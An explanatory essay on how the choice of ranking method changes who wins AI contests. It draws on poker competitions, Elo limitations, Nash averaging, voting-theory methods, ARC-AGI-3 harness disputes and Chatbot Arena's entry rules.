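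Both methods are reasonable. Ranking by total winnings favors programs that take as much as possible from weak opponents, which is a real skill in poker and the one that A has. The run-off favors programs that hold their own against the strongest opponents, so it suits a near-equilibrium program such as Cepheus, which is safe but wins slowly.

The run-off also guarantees a win for any program that beats every other one. One program's winnings are another's losses, so the totals add up to zero. A program that wins all its matches has a total above zero, so it can't be last, and this remains true after each removal. Ranking by total winnings doesn't guarantee that such a program wins, since B beat both its opponents and still finished 60 chips behind A.

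They are also easier to influence by changing who enters. If a second program as weak as C joins the contest, A's total rises to 190 and B's only to 50.

### The poker competition that used both

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which researchers started in 2006, awarded separate titles by the two methods, which it called "total bankroll" and "bankroll instant run-off". Programs played the same cards twice, swapping seats the second time, to reduce the effect of luck.

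The competition's 2010 results show that the choice could matter:

| Game | Winner by total winnings | Winner of the run-off |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit hold'em | PULPO | Rockhopper |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean |
| Three-player limit hold'em | Hyperborean | Hyperborean |

These results are slightly harder to interpret than the example with three programs, because a team could enter a different version for each title. Carnegie Mellon University, which built Tartanian4, and the University of Alberta, which built Hyperborean, both did so in the no-limit game. Some of the difference there may therefore come from how the teams prepared. The separate versions also suggest that developers who know the ranking method build for it. If the organisers had announced one method and switched to the other after the last hand, these teams would have entered programs built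 for the wrong method.

### What a single rating leaves out

Many contests rank players with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If A has rating *R*ₐ and B has rating *R*ᵦ, A's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ) ÷ 400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings expect to score ½ against each other. A player who is 400 points behind expects to score 1/11, or about 0.09.

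After each game, the system adjusts a player's rating by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. A player rated 1600 has an expected score of about 0.09 against one rated 2000. With a constant of 20, the lower-rated player gains 20 × (1 − 0.09), or about 18 points, for a win. A loss lowers that player's rating by only about two points, because the expected score was already close to zero.

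The method works well when results are transitive, but it can't represent a loop. Suppose that A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. The formula predicts a score of 90% when the stronger player is rated about 382 points higher. A must therefore be 382 above B, and B 382 above C, which puts A 764 above C. But A must also be 382 below C, because C beats A in 90% of games. No three ratings can meet all these conditions. The best compromise gives all three players the same rating and predicts an even contest in every match, although one player actually wins 90% of the games.

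Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. Its games against the public put it at the level of a novice. Both ratings are correct, because an Elo rating summarises results against a particular set of opponents, and this program's results depend almost entirely on who those opponents are.

Ratings can favour the wrong player even without a loop. Suppose A, B and C all play each other equally often. B beats A in 55% of their games and C in 60%, while A beats C in 99%. Overall, A wins 72% of its games and B wins 57.5%. Ratings fitted to all the results rank the players in the order of these overall percentages, so they make A the favourite against B, even though B usually wins.

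### Winning by adding copies

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind showed that adding a copy of a competitor can change a ranking, even though the copy provides no new information. For example, if rock, paper and scissors play one another once, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, all three finish on zero. If a second scissors player enters, rock beats both scissors players and loses to paper, so it finishes first with +1. Both scissors players finish on zero, and paper finishes on −1 because it beats rock but loses twice.

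The poker run-off doesn't solve this problem. It would remove paper, which is last, and rock would then beat everyone who remained.

People have won tournaments with a more elaborate version of this trick. Wired's *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004) describes an anniversary tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 entries. Southampton's strategies recognised one another from their opening moves, and most then gave up points to help a few of the others. The team took the top three places, while many of its other entries finished near the bottom.

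Tests made up of many tasks have the same weakness, as this invented example shows:

| Program | Driving game | Maze game | Average | Average after adding two similar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Y | 60 | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |

Whoever puts the test together has made Y the winner, perhaps without meaning to. Mazes may simply be easier to produce.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed choosing the weights by treating the table of results as a game. One imaginary player picks a program and tries to get a high score. The other picks a task and tries to keep the score low. The equilibrium of this game supplies the weights. In the example, the task-picker chooses driving 40% of the time and a maze 60%, and both programs then score 66:

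X: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66
Y: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66

With any other weights, one of the programs would score more than 66, so the task-picker can do no better. Adding mazes divides the 60% among more of them, and the scores stay the same. When programs play each other, both imaginary players pick a program. The extra scissors player then shares its weight with the original, and every program scores zero again. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. The researchers called the method Nash averaging, after the game theorist John Nash.

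They also applied it to published scores on Atari games. On a plain average, the best programs were ahead of the human players. With the equilibrium weights, people tied with them for first place, because those weights favoured games in which people still did well. The usual claim that these programs were superhuman therefore depended partly on which games were in the collection.

But the method has serious drawbacks. In the contest between A, B and C, program B beats both of the others, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on B. Each program's score is then just its result against B, which is −10 for A and −20 for C. If C had lost only 5 chips to B, it would rank above A, even though it lost 100 to A. A little luck can also have a large effect. If A had beaten B by a single chip, all the weight would have moved to A.

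A bad task can do similar damage. If a test includes one puzzle that no program can solve, the task-picker chooses that puzzle every time and all the programs tie on zero. The same puzzle would barely affect an ordinary average. Equilibrium weights protect against duplicated tasks, but somebody still has to check that each task is worth including.

### Tasks as voters

Later researchers looked for better formulas in voting theory, which has dealt with similar problems in elections since the 18th century. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Marc Lanctot, Kate Larson and colleagues treated each task as a voter that ranks the programs by how well they did on it, then used an election method to combine the rankings.

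The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a head-to-head vote should win. In the example with three poker programs, B is this kind of winner. Lanctot and colleagues favoured a method called maximal lotteries, which always chooses such a candidate if there is one. If there isn't, it picks the winner at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would beat the pick on average. In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets a one-third chance, and adding a copy of scissors doesn't change the chances of rock or paper. The researchers also reported that voting methods could predict results better than Elo in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players.

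A follow-up, *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), returned to ordinary ratings but fitted them to contradict as few observed results as possible. This makes a program that beats all the others less likely to be ranked below one of them, as B was under Elo.

Voting methods treat each task as a voter and count only which program did better on it, so they avoid comparing scores on different scales. But they ignore the size of the difference. If X beats Y by one point on three tasks and loses by 80 on two others, X wins the vote 3–2, although most people would probably rather have Y. Copying a task can also change the result, because it adds a voter. Nash averaging handles copied tasks better, but one impossible task can distort its results more easily than it distorts a vote.

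In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. People therefore still have to choose which conditions matter most. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on how voters rank a third. Ranking players by total winnings violates a similar condition in the poker example, since A's lead over B comes entirely from how much each won from C.

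### Two leaders on ARC-AGI-3

Organisers have to decide which results count before they apply any formula. For a language model, this includes choosing the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two harnesses for its puzzle games, whose rules are undisclosed. The Standard harness keeps a model's notes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations (compaction).

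The choice of harness changes which model is ahead:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal reports the Standard scores and the adapter scores for Astra and Argon. Fable's adapter score comes from thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which puts its Standard score at 79%, slightly lower than Faisal's figure but still well ahead of Astra's. ARC Prize's results table has matching figures of 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2, though it doesn't name the harness. It also lists another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 99.09%. If that score came from the adapter too, which seems likely, Fable falls from first place to third.

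The top two models do swap places with the adapter, but Fable's lead under the Standard harness is more convincing than Astra's with the adapter. Fable leads by 11 points, while Astra leads by 2.3 points on 55 games, each worth about 1.8 points. According to ARC Prize, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% with the adapter at the four highest reasoning settings, and higher settings did not reliably score better. Differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The adapter makes the games too easy to separate the leading models.

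This case is also less clearly a change in ranking alone than the poker example. The puzzles and the models' weights stayed the same, but a model plays differently when it can remember its reasoning. Choosing a harness, the software around the model, therefore means choosing which of two competitors to rank: the model with minimal software or the model with the memory its developer intended it to have.

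### The arguments for each harness

In July 2026, OpenAI argued for using the richer harness. With reasoning preserved and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its own products, so a test without them measures a version of the model that few customers would use.

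The ARC Prize Foundation argues for a common harness so that a benchmark measures the model and not the intelligence of the people who built software for it. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University that supports this. With a hand-written harness that supplied knowledge the model lacked, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

A 2026 project called Schema shows how much a harness can add. Its harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report a score of about 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games in the official harness.

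Part of this result comes from another qualification rule, the one for repeated attempts. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game with a score below 80, and the better score counted. Such a rule raises scores even if the second player is no stronger than the first. A model that scores 90 half the time and 40 otherwise averages 65 on one attempt. If it replays each game where it scored 40 once and keeps the better score, its average rises to 77.5.

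OpenAI's settings, unlike these harnesses, contain nothing about puzzle games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledges that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies offer different settings, but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

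This seems sensible, and it weakens the claim that a common harness is automatically fair, since identical software can suit one company's models better than another's. But once each company supplies its own settings, a difference in scores may reflect the software more than the model. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapter better shows what a customer can get from each one.

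The dispute also produced some poor comparisons. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores came from different harnesses and also from different games, because OpenAI had used the public set. In September, according to TNW, OpenAI declared the start of the era of artificial general intelligence based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with the adapter. The same model had scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

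An organiser can also use cost to decide who qualifies. GPT-6 Astra's best result with the adapter cost $18,817, and its Standard run cost even more, so strictly enforcing ARC Prize's $10,000 limit would have excluded both. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning, which improved its results and also made it cheaper to run, mostly because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27 versions

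Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The organisers, now a company called LMArena, turn millions of these votes into ratings much like the Elo ratings used in chess.

In August 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, changed the ranking formula but kept the same votes. They had noticed that people tended to prefer long answers with plenty of headings and lists, so they estimated how much these features affected the votes and removed that effect from the ranking. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. If the aim is to measure the content of an answer, this is an improvement. But an answer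 may be longer because it explains more, and the adjustment probably removes some of the credit for that too.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised the rules for entering models. The researchers analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models and concluded that a few large companies had privately tested many versions and published only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

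Choosing the highest-rated of many versions raises a company's score even if the versions are all equally good, which gives it an advantage over a company with only one. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of ten equally good versions will look about 15 points better than it is, on average, and the highest-rated of 27 about 20 points better.

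The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30%. The questions in this data are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena replied that any developer could test versions privately, and that a company that chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. It said that a published model keeps collecting votes, which soon correct an initial score inflated by luck. It also objected that the training experiment used a separate test judged by a language model instead of human voters, and it disputed some of the paper's figures on open models.

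New votes deal well with the part of the problem that comes from luck, but not with the rest. The 27 versions presumably differed, and a company that publishes the one voters like most keeps that advantage however many votes come in. The high rating is then an accurate measure of what Arena voters like, but it may be a weaker measure of how good the model is at anything else.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public later entered at 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed the leaderboard's rules. A requirement that the ranked model be the one people can download seems hard to object to, even though it lowered Meta's rank by 30 places.

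### Correcting a measurement or moving the goalposts

People who propose a new criterion after losing attract suspicion, but they may be right. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first match against Stockfish, in 2017. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that Stockfish had run with too little memory, in a version a year old, and with a fixed minute for each move. The fixed time made Stockfish's time management useless.

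The objections would have applied to any serious computer chess event, and they could be tested. DeepMind held a longer match with more normal time limits and better hardware for Stockfish, and published the result in Science in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. Under these conditions its score fell from 64% to about 57%, but it still won the match.

The timing of a change matters because competitors prepare for the criterion they know about. If the poker organisers had promised the title to the program with the highest total winnings, A would have earned it. Switching to the run-off afterwards would be unfair to A's developers, who might have built a more cautious program for a run-off. But B's developers could still point out that B beat A, and suggest the run-off for the following year.

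The choice of ranking also depends on what the contest is supposed to find out. KataGo would probably win a tournament of Go programs ranked by average results, but if programs were ranked by their worst result against any opponent, it would do badly as soon as someone entered an adversary. A tournament organiser might find that an absurd reason to take away its title, but the worst result may be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a similar system that others will try to make fail. Changing the formula can only reveal a weakness that was already present in the way a program plays and that the average had hidden.

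Bigger changes are easier to justify when the old results remain valid. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, now that the leading models have nearly reached the maximum on its earlier tests. It has always said its tests measure what people can still learn more efficiently than machines, so a harder test fits that purpose. Astra also keeps its 100% on the old one. The organisers who told Lenat that they would end the Traveller tournaments if he won again had no comparable measurement to improve. Their condition applied only to him, and its only purpose was to stop him from winning.
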